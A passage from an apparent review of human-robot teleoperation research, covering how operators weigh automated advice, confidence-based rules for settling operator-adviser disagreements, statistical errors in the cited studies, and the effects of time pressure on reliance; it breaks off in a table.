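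Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova studied 200 people recruited online in *A Tale of Two Suggestions* (2020). Each participant acted as a remote operator helping a household robot fetch a cup and carry it to a couch. The robot needed help because the cup was in another room, a jug was hiding it, the robot had lost track of its own location, or several things had failed together. The participant chose one of 17 actions, then watched a recording of the robot carrying it out, and had up to 20 attempts to finish the task.

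Ten groups of 20 people took part. One group received no advice, and the others received suggested diagnoses, such as "the robot has collided", suggested actions, or both. The suggestions were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. A wrong set of action suggestions contained three actions that were possible but not the best next step, so following one usually wasted an attempt rather than causing an accident.

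Suggested actions helped far more than diagnoses. All 20 people who received only action suggestions that were always right completed the task, compared with 12 of the 20 who received diagnoses that were 90% accurate. Action suggestions multiplied the odds of success by an estimated 6.6 compared with no advice (plausible range 1.3 to 29). Diagnoses made people better at identifying the fault, but on their own did not reliably help people fix it.

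Success was lowest when the advice was 90% accurate and higher at both 80% and 100%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people trusted the 90% adviser too much, but this explanation doesn't fit well with how often people followed the advice. The group that received only action suggestions at 90% accuracy followed them least, with a median rate of 55%, compared with 76% when the suggestions were always right.

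The two accuracy levels were also identical in practice for anyone who finished within four attempts, which was possible in three of the four situations. The wrong suggestions came at the second and twelfth attempts at 90%, and at the second, fifth, twelfth and fifteenth at 80%, so these people saw exactly one wrong set at either level. With only 20 people in each group, the dip at 90% may be due to chance.

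Banerjee and colleagues recommend showing a diagnosis alongside a suggested action, because the diagnosis may help people notice when the action is wrong. Their graphs offer slight support for this, but they did not test statistically whether the effect of errors depended on the type of advice. Their reported rates of following advice also combine right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how often people rejected the wrong ones.

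A more recent experiment shows that advice can improve decisions on average while making people worse at catching errors. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues asked 142 students to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 120 missions, with up to a minute for each choice. They had to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and allow for obstacles such as traffic. The software sometimes missed an obstacle or miscalculated its effect. For half the missions, it also recommended a vehicle, sometimes wrongly.

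People chose faster and more accurately when they had a recommendation. But people who could see the software's calculations were worse at judging whether those calculations were right when they also had a recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues think people checked the calculations less closely once the software had offered an answer. If so, an operator who has had months of good advice may struggle to spot a rare recommendation that would trap the robot.

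### Advice fitted to the operator

An operator may prefer a different route from the one an adviser recommends, even when the adviser has the facts right. Two drivers can both judge a slope correctly, yet one will take a steep short cut that the other would go round. In *PATH*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an adviser, PATH-Net, that fits its recommended routes and speeds to the operator's tolerance for risk.

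PATH-Net, which was trained on people's drives, uses laser and camera data and the vehicle's last three seconds of motion to produce five maps. Each map gives every patch of ground a recommended speed and a score, which is higher for ground that is worse to cross. The operator answers five questions about risk and control, and the answers determine how the software combines the maps. For a cautious operator, it uses the highest of the five scores and the lowest of the five speeds for each patch. For a bold operator, it uses the average score and the highest speed. If the maps give a ditch scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the combined score is 0.8 for the cautious operator and 0.4 for the bold one, so the cautious operator is more likely to get a route around the ditch.

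Fifteen people each drove a ground vehicle by remote control 15 times over a hillside near Beijing, producing 225 trajectories. The researchers trained the software on data from nine of these people and tested it on others. When the software's bold or cautious setting matched the operator, the path it recommended was on average about 16 centimetres from the one the operator had driven. With the opposite setting, the gap was about 60 centimetres. The test included only one bold and one cautious operator, so it can't show how well the method would suit other people of either type.

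Meng and colleagues report average NASA-TLX scores of 34.7 without recommendations and 22.2 with them, which they describe as ratings of expected workload. Participants first rated driving without extra information about the terrain, then rated the same kind of task after reviewing PATH-Net's recommended routes and speeds. The paper also mentions ratings after each trial, but it reports no drives in which people used live advice, so it gives no acceptance rate and no evidence that anyone drove better. Everyone rated the two conditions in the same order, so familiarity with the task or a wish to please the researchers could have lowered the second score. Meng and colleagues say the difference is not evidence that the advice reduced workload.

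An earlier simulation did measure what people did with advice fitted to their values. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had students lead a soldier through 40 buildings that might contain gunmen. At each building they could send in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or save the time and risk losing health. The right choice depended on how much someone valued health relative to saving time. One version of the adviser inferred this preference from the person's earlier choices and based its recommendations on it, while another used fixed values.

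In an experiment with 24 people, the software started with no information about what people usually prefer. Participants followed the fitted advice 89% of the time and the fixed advice 70% of the time. They also trusted the fitted advice more and reported less workload with it. Their performance, scored by the values each person had stated beforehand, rose from 45.9 to 51.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, with 30 people, the software started from the typical preferences of earlier participants. People followed both kinds of advice about 90% of the time and said they would be less inclined to rely on the fitted advice.

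Tailoring advice to operators can make them much more likely to accept it without clearly improving results. It helps avoid disagreements over preferences, which waste attention and may teach operators to ignore the adviser. But operators still need warnings about hazards they can't see, such as a hidden hole, whether they drive cautiously or boldly.

### When recommending the best action does harm

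Even advice that is always right can leave an operator worse off than no advice. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a small example, adapted here to a robot at a junction. The long way is worth 0.5 points. A short cut leads to a fork, where one branch is worth 1 point and the other loses 1. The operator doesn't know which branch is which, so without advice they take the long way.

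The adviser knows the right branch, so it recommends the short cut and then that branch. Suppose the operator accepts each recommendation with probability *a*, and otherwise does what they would have done alone. They take the long way with probability 1 − *a*. If they reach the fork, they either follow the advice or guess, and a guess is right half the time. Their average score from the fork works out at *a*, so the average for the whole trip is:

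0.5 × (1 − *a*) + *a*²

An operator who always accepts the advice scores 1, and one who accepts it 80% of the time averages 0.74. At 50% the average is 0.5, the same as without advice, and at 25% it falls to 0.44. The first recommendation leads the operator away from a route they can manage alone and towards a choice where they need advice, which they may then reject. It is better to recommend the longer route to operators who accept less than half of the advice.

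The break-even point depends on the stakes. Here *a* is the chance that an operator who disagrees with the adviser gives way. If the wrong branch lost the operator 3 points instead of 1, *a* would have to exceed 0.75 for the operator to gain from the advice. Most measured acceptance rates are above 75%, but they overstate *a* because they include cases where the operator already agreed. If an operator's own choice matches the advice 60% of the time, the 80.6% acceptance rate in Rosenfeld and colleagues' two-step warehouse experiment corresponds to an *a* of only about 0.52.

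Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, developed a general method for planning advice that people only partly follow. Dieckow and Murena later proposed an adviser that estimates how likely the operator is to accept its advice and what the operator will do after rejecting it, then uses both estimates to plan its advice. They prove that if both estimates are correct, the advice never lowers the operator's expected score. In their simulations, the adviser did the most harm when it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept.

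Their users were all simulated, and a real operator who has just followed advice into a dangerous passage may listen more carefully to the next recommendation. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' warehouse, students followed the two-step adviser less often and still packed more orders, so partly followed plans don't always do harm. But an operator there who ignores the second step can usually go back to it a minute later, which may not be possible when a robot is halfway through a collapsing corridor.

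## What happens when operator and adviser disagree, and should the more confident one decide?

When an operator and an automated adviser disagree, the operator usually has the final say. The maximum-confidence rule instead gives the decision to whichever is more confident, but the argument for it depends on assumptions that may not hold for real operators and advisers. Researchers at the University of Oxford and University College London have tested the rule on people driving simulated robots, first in pairs and then with an artificial adviser. The rule did better than the operators' own final choices, though errors in the published figures make it hard to tell by how much.

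Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who began this work, questioned the operator's final say because earlier research had found that showing people an AI's confidence helped them judge how far to trust it but did not improve the decisions they made with it. The team suspected that this was because the person still decided, and did not always choose the answer with the higher confidence.

### Where the rule came from

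The rule that the more confident one decides grew out of experiments on vision. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly more contrast than the rest, and each person decided alone which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer. In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar ability did better together than their better member did alone.

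Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's sensitivity, *s*, by how steeply their answers shifted from one display to the other as the difference in contrast grew. If two people share only their confidence, the model that best fitted the results predicts a joint sensitivity of:

*s* of the pair = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

Two equally sensitive people gain 41% in sensitivity by deciding together. If one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, the pair's sensitivity is 1.3 / 1.41 = 0.92, so the better member should work alone. The pair breaks even when the weaker member's sensitivity is about 0.4 times the better member's. To test this, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one member's display. Most of the pairs below that ratio did worse than their better member.

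This can happen even when both people report their confidence honestly. If the more sensitive person sees almost no difference between the displays, the difference is probably small, and a strong impression in the other person is probably noise. The pair follows that impression anyway because the person who has it is more confident. If the two could share what they saw and how noisy it was, their joint sensitivity would be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is 1.04 in the same example and never lower than the better member's sensitivity. So an adviser that shows the operator its laser scan may help in cases where showing only a confidence figure would do harm.

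In further experiments, pairs who could tell each other only their choices did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Pairs who could talk freely did better than their better member without ever learning the right answer. This is encouraging for rescue crews, who often don't find out whether they were right.

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) showed that two people's combined answers can be more accurate than those of the better member, even if the two never talk. In a similar task, 38 people worked alone and rated their confidence. Koriat matched them by accuracy into 19 virtual pairs and, on each trial, took the more confident member's answer. This procedure, which he called maximum confidence slating, was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better members. It beat the better member in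 18 of the 19 pairs.

Choosing the more confident person's answer failed on questions that most people get wrong. When two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong. Koriat found the same with pairs of irregular lines when most people misjudged which line was longer. On those, the more accurate partner was right 25% of the time, but choosing the more confident partner's answer gave the right answer only 17% of the time. Choosing the *less* confident partner's answer would have given the right answer 34% of the time.

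*When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) argues that confidence tracks how many other people would give the same answer, so it is a good guide to the truth only when most people are right. Koriat called this the amplification hypothesis, because following the more confident person amplifies whatever most people already believe. A robot operator might face the same problem when still water looks like solid floor on camera. An adviser trained on people's labels of such pictures could make the same mistake.

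In *Does interaction matter?* (2014), Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues compared the joint decisions of 29 pairs with the rule of taking the more confident member's answer. The rule was more accurate than the better member alone only when the less sensitive member had more than about 60% of the other's sensitivity. When the ratio was below about 80%, the pairs' own decisions were more accurate than the rule. People gave more weight to a partner whose confidence had been a better guide to accuracy, which the rule cannot do, but they had 256 trials with feedback in which to learn this. Bang and colleagues also tested taking the faster answer, which would spare a busy operator from rating their confidence, but this was more accurate than the better member in only five pairs.

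*The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* compares letting the more confident person decide with several other rules, including averaging the two people's confidence and adding their confidence together up to a limit, and reports that all of them could make two people better than one. With only two people, the rules mostly make the same choice. If one person chooses the left side with a confidence of 3 and the other chooses the right with 2, adding these with opposite signs leaves 1 in favour of the left, which is also the more confident person's answer. The experiments therefore support using confidence to settle disagreements, but they aren't evidence for one particular formula.

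### A choice between two robots

In the Oxford experiments, participants had to drive two simulated robots to judge which one responded faster. They drove one after the other towards a traffic cone on the far side of a narrow doorway, using four keys to steer, and had 6 seconds with each. One robot responded to commands after 50 milliseconds and the other after 70 to 150. Participants then chose the robot they thought was faster and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Each participant did this 100 times.

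The software reduced the difference in delay by 20 milliseconds after two right answers in a row and increased it by 20 milliseconds after each wrong answer. The difficulty therefore settled where a person had an even chance of being right twice in a row, which means about a 71% chance of being right each time (0.71² ≈ 0.5). This kept most participants close to 70% accuracy, whatever their skill.

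The researchers measured how informative each person's confidence was with AUROC2. Suppose an operator makes ten choices. The seven right ones have confidence ratings of 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the three wrong ones have ratings of 3, 2 and 1. Pairing each right choice with each wrong one gives 21 comparisons. The right choice has the higher rating in 15 of them, the ratings are equal in 4, and the wrong choice has the higher rating in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the four ties add 2 and AUROC2 is (15 + 2) / 21 = 0.81. In a group of 100 people who did the task without an adviser, scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.85 and averaged 0.65. A score below 0.5 means someone tends to be more confident when wrong.

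AUROC2 also gives a simple estimate of how well the maximum-confidence rule should work. With two options, one of the two judges in any disagreement is right and the other is wrong. If they err independently and use the confidence scale in the same way, the chance that the right one is more confident equals their AUROC2, counting ties as half. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time are both right in 49% of cases and disagree in 42%, so:

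joint accuracy = 0.49 + 0.42 × AUROC2

An AUROC2 of 0.5 gives 70%, the same as either judge alone. At 0.65 the result is 76%, and at 0.81 it is 83%.

### Pairs of operators

In *Group decision-making in robot teleoperation* (2025), the Oxford group applied the rule to pairs of human operators. They kept 80 of their 100 participants and combined them into all 3,160 possible pairs. The members of these virtual pairs never met. The researchers matched their trials by delay and took the more confident person's answer as the pair's decision.

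Overall, the rule was more accurate than the better member of each pair. The gain shrank as the gap in skill grew, and the rule did worse than the better member when the members' success rates differed by more than 8 percentage points. This is close to the break-even gap of about 9 points that the simple estimate gives for an average accuracy of 67% and an AUROC2 of 0.6, roughly the averages in this experiment.

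The result also depended on how informative each person's confidence was.

| AUROC2 of the two members | Virtual pairs | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both above 0.65 | 288 | The rule |
| One above 0.65, one below 0.55 | 264 | The rule |
| Both below 0.55 | 242 | The better member |

The estimate predicts the failure in the last row. When confidence contains no information about who is right, following the more confident person means choosing between the two at random, so their joint accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies. That average is below the better person's accuracy unless the two are equally accurate.

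The statistics overstate how certain these results are. For the 288 pairs in the first row, the Oxford group reports a t value of 1.39 and a p-value below 0.0001. A t value measures the size of a difference relative to the noise in the data, and 1.39 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16, which is not significant. The 1.39 may be a misprint, because the mixed pairs in the second row had a t value of 10.86 even though one member's confidence was less informative.

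Each of the 80 people also appears in 79 pairs, so one unusual driver affects all 79. The test on the 288 pairs treats them as 576 independent observations, but they come from only 25 people. A test that accounted for this repetition would give much larger p-values. The direction of the results is still believable because it agrees with the earlier experiments on vision.

The virtual pairs also could not reveal the problem Koriat found. In his experiments, everyone saw the same lines, so misleading lines could fool both members of a pair. Here the two members had driven at the same delays, but not necessarily from the same starting point or through the same doorway. If a particular starting point made the slower robot feel more responsive, it would not have fooled both members together.

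### An operator and an artificial adviser

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced one of the two people with an artificial adviser, again with 100 participants. They set the adviser to be right 70% of the time rather than having it analyse the robots' movements, and drew its confidence ratings from those of earlier participants. For example, if those participants had given a rating of 4 to 40% of their right answers at a certain difficulty, the adviser would give a 4 to about 40% of its right recommendations at that difficulty. Ratings for its wrong recommendations were drawn from participants' wrong answers in the same way.

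The researchers made two versions of the adviser, one using confidence ratings from people with an AUROC2 of at least 0.65 and the other using ratings from people with 0.55 or less. They excluded 20 participants whose accuracy was below 65% or who gave the same rating in more than 95 of the 100 trials. Of the remaining 80 participants, 42 had the high-AUROC2 adviser and 38 had the low one. Excluding people who almost always gave the same rating makes sense in an experiment, but it favours the rule that the more confident one decides, because that rule is of little use when an operator's confidence never changes.

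Participants chose a robot and rated their confidence, saw the adviser's choice and rating, and then kept or changed their answer. Changes from wrong to right made up 42.5% of the total with the high-AUROC2 adviser and 28.4% with the other, while changes from right to wrong made up 11.0% and 25.6%. *Is Confidence All You Need?* (2025), an earlier workshop version of the study, also concluded that advisers whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy are more likely to talk people out of right answers.

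Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of settling the disagreements. The operators' final choices were more accurate than their first ones, but less accurate than those made by the maximum-confidence rule. The third method, a Thompson sampling bandit, also did worse than the rule. This algorithm counts how often each side has been right, draws a random accuracy for each from the range that its record makes plausible, and follows the side with the higher draw. As the records grow, the ranges narrow, and the algorithm settles on the more accurate side.

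Nguyen and colleagues conclude from this that confidence on each trial predicts accuracy better than overall performance does. But the bandit had almost nothing to learn, because the operators and the adviser were about equally accurate. The adjustable difficulty kept the operators at about 70%, and the adviser's accuracy was fixed at 70%. Suppose instead that the adviser was right 90% of the time, the operator 60%, and both had an AUROC2 of 0.65. They would disagree in 42% of cases and both be right in 54%, so the rule would be right about 81% of the time, while a bandit that had learned to follow the adviser would approach 90%.

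Operators also made less accurate final choices when their confidence ratings were distributed very differently from the adviser's. This difference accounted for about 18% of the variation in accuracy between people. The link may not be a separate finding, because the analysis combined both advisers, and the low-AUROC2 adviser could have produced both unusual ratings and worse decisions.

### Errors in the published figures

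Several results in the adviser study are inconsistent. Nguyen and colleagues describe the figures for changed answers as shares of all changes. With two robots to choose from, every change must be from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so the two shares should total 100%. They total 53% for the high-AUROC2 adviser and 54% for the low-AUROC2 one.

One possible explanation is that the researchers also counted cases in which people changed only their confidence. If so, 80% of the actual switches were improvements with the high-AUROC2 adviser, compared with 53% with the low-AUROC2 one. The low-AUROC2 adviser would then have neither helped nor harmed decisions much.

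Another possibility is that 42.5% and 28.4% are shares of the answers that were wrong at first, while 11.0% and 25.6% are shares of those that were right. Operators who started at 70% accuracy would then have risen to about 75% with the high-AUROC2 adviser and fallen to about 61% with the low-AUROC2 one. The published figures therefore leave it unclear whether an adviser with poor confidence is useless or harmful.

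The difference in good changes may also be less certain than the paper suggests. If the margins given with these percentages are standard errors, the p-value for that difference is about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in bad changes is more certain, with a p-value of about 0.004.

The accuracy figures have a similar problem: the rule's accuracy with the high-AUROC2 adviser is 64.3% in one place and 75.0% a few lines later. The first figure is compared with 60.2% for the operators' final choices, and the second with 70.5% for the rule with the low-AUROC2 adviser.

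The lower figures may count only disagreements, while the higher ones count all trials. If the operator and adviser err independently and are each right 70% of the time, getting 64.3% of disagreements right gives an overall accuracy of 76%, close to the reported 75.0%. On this reading, the rule beats the operator by 4 points in disagreements but by only about 1.7 points across all decisions, because the operator and adviser agree in the other 58% of cases.

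Alternatively, the results may be mislabelled. The rule may have scored 64.3% and the operator 60.2% with the low-AUROC2 adviser, and 75.0% and 70.5% with the high-AUROC2 one. The rule would then lead by 4.1 and 4.5 points respectively. The rule does better under both readings, but they differ considerably on how much a better adviser would improve its results.

The significance tests have the same faults as those for human pairs. The test comparing the rule with the operators' choices treats more than 4,800 observations as independent, although they came from 80 people. In another analysis, Nguyen and colleagues virtually paired the low-AUROC2 adviser with every participant who had driven at the same difficulty. They report that the better member of each pair slightly outperformed the rule, with a t value of −1.15 and a p-value below 0.001. The correct p-value for that t value is about 0.25,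 so the test did not detect a difference. Nguyen and colleagues do not appear to have published a corrected version.

These errors do not overturn the main result. By the simple estimate, the rule should settle about 65% of disagreements correctly when the AUROC2 is 0.65, and earlier experiments on people found similar kinds of gains. But the published margins are not reliable enough for deciding whether taking the final choice away from operators is worthwhile.

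### Confidence on a common scale

AUROC2 depends only on the order of the ratings. If the operator in the earlier example wrote 97%, 98%, 99% and 100% instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, their AUROC2 would still be 0.81, even though they would be claiming at least 97% confidence in answers that are right only 70% of the time. Someone with a high AUROC2 can therefore be poorly calibrated, although *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) calls an agent well-calibrated if it is confident when correct and uncertain when wrong.

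The difference matters because the maximum-confidence rule compares one judge's number with another's. Suppose an adviser's confidence ratings always fall between 97% and 100%, while the operator's run from 55% to 90%. Both are right 70% of the time and have an AUROC2 of 0.81. If they used the same scale, the rule would be right 83% of the time. Here it always follows the adviser, so joint accuracy stays at 70%.

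The Oxford experiments largely avoided this problem because the adviser's ratings came from people using the same four-point scale. A real robot's software might produce its confidence in a completely different way. A coarse scale also allows ties. If operator and adviser used the four ratings equally often and independently, they would be equally confident in a quarter of their disagreements, and the rule would need another way to decide.

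One remedy is to rescale both sides' confidence ratings to the same average and spread, as Koriat did. A crew could do this from a record of past ratings, without knowing who was right. But an adviser that is right 90% of the time should be more confident on average than an operator who is right 60% of the time, and rescaling removes that useful difference. Bang and colleagues found that rescaling helped pairs with similar ability and slightly harmed unequal ones.

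Two people can develop a common scale for confidence by talking. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes earlier work in which partners came to express their confidence in the same language, and those who aligned more closely gained more accuracy. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that advisers should likewise adjust their confidence to their human partner. Only making the numbers look alike would have the same drawback as rescaling.

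Other methods don't compare the two sides' confidence. Li and Steyvers, for example, describe a switch-point, a level of displayed confidence above which the operator should accept the advice. It works whether it falls at 60% or 99%, but finding it requires a record of outcomes.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a related method on a rating task without robots. Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and people 75.1%. The researchers used the AI's answers unless its confidence was low, in which case they used people's. In those low-confidence cases, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The combination was significantly more accurate than the AI alone, and it needed only the AI's confidence, not people's. For a robot crew, the equivalent would be an adviser that normally decides but hands the choice back to the operator when its confidence is low.

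### Confidence and knowledge

When people disagree with an AI, they may have better evidence to go on than either side's confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined how teams answering questions chose between their own answer and those of two AI systems. Excluding cases where the team adopted an answer that both systems agreed on, teams relied on their own knowledge in 75% of choices and were right in 91% of those. They relied on the AI's explanation in 10% and were right 83% of the time. They relied on confidence in fewer than 4% and were right 55% of the time.

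The last figure probably rests on only about 11 choices. The comparison is also uneven, because teams may have relied on confidence only when they knew nothing about the subject. Still, it shows that the maximum-confidence rule would discard knowledge such as an operator's memory that a corridor floods, unless that knowledge raised the operator's confidence rating above the adviser's.

Letting the more confident side decide also gives operators a reason to exaggerate their confidence, which people in the experiments had little reason to do. An operator who knows that the adviser may overrule a rating of 3 but not a 4 could start rating every decision 4, which would make the ratings useless. Nobody has tested whether operators would do this with a real robot.

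The Oxford results best support the rule for decisions such as which of two parked robots to send into a building, where the operator has time to give an honest confidence rating and either wrong choice may do about equal harm. They give weaker support for letting software overrule someone who is steering. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite time pressure and heavy demands on attention as reasons for their work, but none of the Oxford experiments varied either. Participants had stopped driving before they judged the robots or saw any advice. In the adviser study, 100 trials took about an hour, or about 36 seconds each, and driving took only about a third of that time.

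Bang and colleagues note that people are usually more confident in their faster answers when they can take their time, but in their slower answers when they are under pressure to be quick. An operator's confidence ratings from unhurried training may therefore be a poor guide to what the same ratings mean in an emergency.

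## Does time pressure make people follow advice more?

Time pressure usually makes people follow advice more, but much of the increase may be sensible. People judge less accurately when they are rushed, so good advice differs from their own judgment more often and is more likely to be right when it does. There is weaker evidence that time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice, and very little evidence of any kind from people operating robots.

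### Three effects of a deadline

A deadline can make the operator's own judgement worse. In the corridor example, the operator was right 70% of the time and the adviser 80%, and they disagreed in 38 corridors out of 100. If time pressure cuts the operator's accuracy to 60%, they disagree in 44 corridors, and the adviser is right in 32 of those. An operator who accepts half of all disputed advice would then change course 22 times instead of 19, despite being no more willing to accept advice. Disputed advice would also be right 73% of the time, up from 63%, so the operator would have good reason to accept more of it.

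A deadline also leaves less time to check the advice, which can make the operator accept more of it or less. In the original example, disputed advice is right 63% of the time and a second look is right 90% of the time, so an operator who always looks again will accept about 60% of the disputed advice. If there is no time to look and both mistakes are equally bad, the operator should accept all of it, even though they will then accept wrong advice in 37% of disagreements, up from 4%. If wrongly accepting is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting, as with the stairwell that could trap the robot, the operator should reject all of it.

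Finally, a deadline can change how readily people accept advice, even when the evidence is the same. A rushed operator may accept a recommendation because that is the quickest way to decide, or ignore it because changing plans takes effort. This effect best fits the term "over-reliance" and is the hardest to isolate.

Researchers can distinguish greater readiness to accept advice, worse checking and over-reliance by asking for a first answer under the deadline, then showing the advice and letting people change their answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, measures how often people switch from a wrong first answer to right advice and how often they keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong. People who have only become readier to accept advice will accept more of both right and wrong advice, while those who have become worse at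 checking will accept the two at more similar rates. Accepting more wrong advice counts as over-reliance only if people would have done better by accepting less advice.

### Two seconds to look at a face

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People answered, saw the verdict of simulated face-recognition software, and answered again, with no time limit on either answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the software was right 92.3% of the time.

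| Time to look | First answers right | Final answers right | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People changed significantly more answers after 2 seconds than after 10, and the changes improved their accuracy more. But they also had more wrong answers to change. Because the software was nearly always right, most disagreements came from people's own mistakes. Dividing the number of changed answers by the number of wrong first answers therefore roughly estimates how often people switched to the software's answer when it differed from theirs. This rate was 48% at 2 seconds, 49% at 5 and 46% at 10. By this estimate, most of the increase in changed answers came from worse first answers, as Hua and colleagues also suggest, and people were hardly more willing to accept advice.

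People followed the software's advice too rarely at every time limit. Someone who always copied the software would have been right 92.3% of the time, well above the best assisted score. People switched to its answer most often when they had called their first answer a guess, but they still rejected a lot of good advice.

It is less clear whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice. When the software was wrong, assisted accuracy fell by 44% of its starting value at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The difference between the time limits was not statistically significant, although the larger drops at the shorter limits would fit greater over-reliance under pressure. Each person saw only two software errors at each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces produced the same general pattern of results,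 but it did not reach significance despite a large sample.

The photographs also disappeared before the advice arrived, whatever the time limit, so nobody could look again. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about the harm from a poor first look, but little about the harm from having no time to check.

### How much weight experts give to advice

When advice is a number, people can accept it in part. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

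The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate on a scale from 0 to 1. If an expert went from 30% to 40% after seeing the AI's estimate of 50%, the weight on the advice was 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a significant difference (p = 0.017).

Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a stronger pull towards the AI's number when mental resources are short. But the experts also had reason to trust themselves less. Working alone, they missed the true figure by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. For two independent estimates with no consistent bias, the best weights depend on the squared errors:

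weight on the AI / weight on oneself = own error² / AI's error²

The countdown raised the experts' squared error by about 27%. If 0.48 was the right weight to give the advice without the countdown, the ratio of that weight to the weight on their own estimates should rise from 0.92 to 1.18, which corresponds to a weight of 0.54 on the advice. A rise of this size is what good judgement would produce, but the exact match with the observed weight is partly luck, because the experiment was small and nobody knows whether 0.48 was right.

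The measure also has the weakness of ignoring the direction of a change. If an expert's estimate falls from 30% to 25% while the AI says 50%, the formula gives a weight of 0.17, although the expert moved away from the advice. A countdown that makes estimates more erratic could therefore raise the score without making experts follow the advice more. In a second analysis that accounts for direction, experts also gave the AI more weight under pressure, 0.48 compared with 0.41, but the researchers report no test of that difference.

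They also counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, treating an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. This happened in 19 of 280 assisted estimates (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the experts' average error was larger under time pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but 19 cases in each condition are too few to support a firm conclusion.

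In total, the AI's advice moved experts' estimates across the 25% line 67 times, and 38 of those moves were from right to wrong. The advice made the estimates more accurate on average but did slightly more harm than good at the threshold where a doctor might act on them. A robot operator could have the same problem with an adviser that estimates the width of a gap, because a smaller average error is little use if the remaining errors occur when the gap is about as wide as the robot.

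### When the aid is no better than the person

The idea that time pressure makes people depend more on advice goes back at least to *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009). Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

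Time pressure can reduce under-reliance on automated advice. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, report that people in earlier work who had plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. When they were hurried, they followed it and did at least as well as the aid. Tunstall and Rice found that this benefit was smaller for targets that were easy to find, presumably because people needed less help with those. *Algorithm Reliance* describes a similar effect in a laboratory version of customer service, where people were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when the workload was high.

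A luggage-screening experiment found no such effect. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 beginners search X-ray images for guns and knives. Participants uncovered each image bit by bit with a mouse, so the researchers could see how much they had searched. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other 10. For half the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated in advance whether there was a threat.

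Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people depended more on an automated aid when hurried. Participants were right 83.7% of the time with a 5-second limit and 90.4% with a 10-second limit. They did slightly worse with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and the aid's effect did not differ significantly between the two time limits. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, and that participants in their own experiment were already more accurate than the aid, so they had little reason to rely on it.

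That explanation fits the 10-second group better than the 5-second group, whose accuracy was close to the aid's. It also leaves out that the aid's all-clears were more reliable than its alarms. In each block of 60 bags, half of which contained a weapon, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon. An alarm was therefore right 29 times out of 37 (78%), and an all-clear was right 22 times out of 23 (96%). A hurried screener could have searched less after an all-clear and used the time saved to check the alarms. People did search less of the harmless bags when they had the aid, but the time saved did not make them more accurate overall.

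These results are compatible if time pressure makes people follow advice more mainly when the pressure is severe and the aid clearly performs better than they do. A robot operator may have an unreliable aid and no way to tell how reliable it is.

### Seeing the advice first

The order in which people see the problem and the advice also matters. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles about choosing a medicine for a sick alien. The best medicine earned a full point and a second-best one earned half. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some people saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others had to answer before they saw it.

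In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, some participants saw two timers on the screen and the rest saw none. One timer counted down the 20-minute session, and the other showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

| | Score without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% and 51% | 86 and 44 | – |
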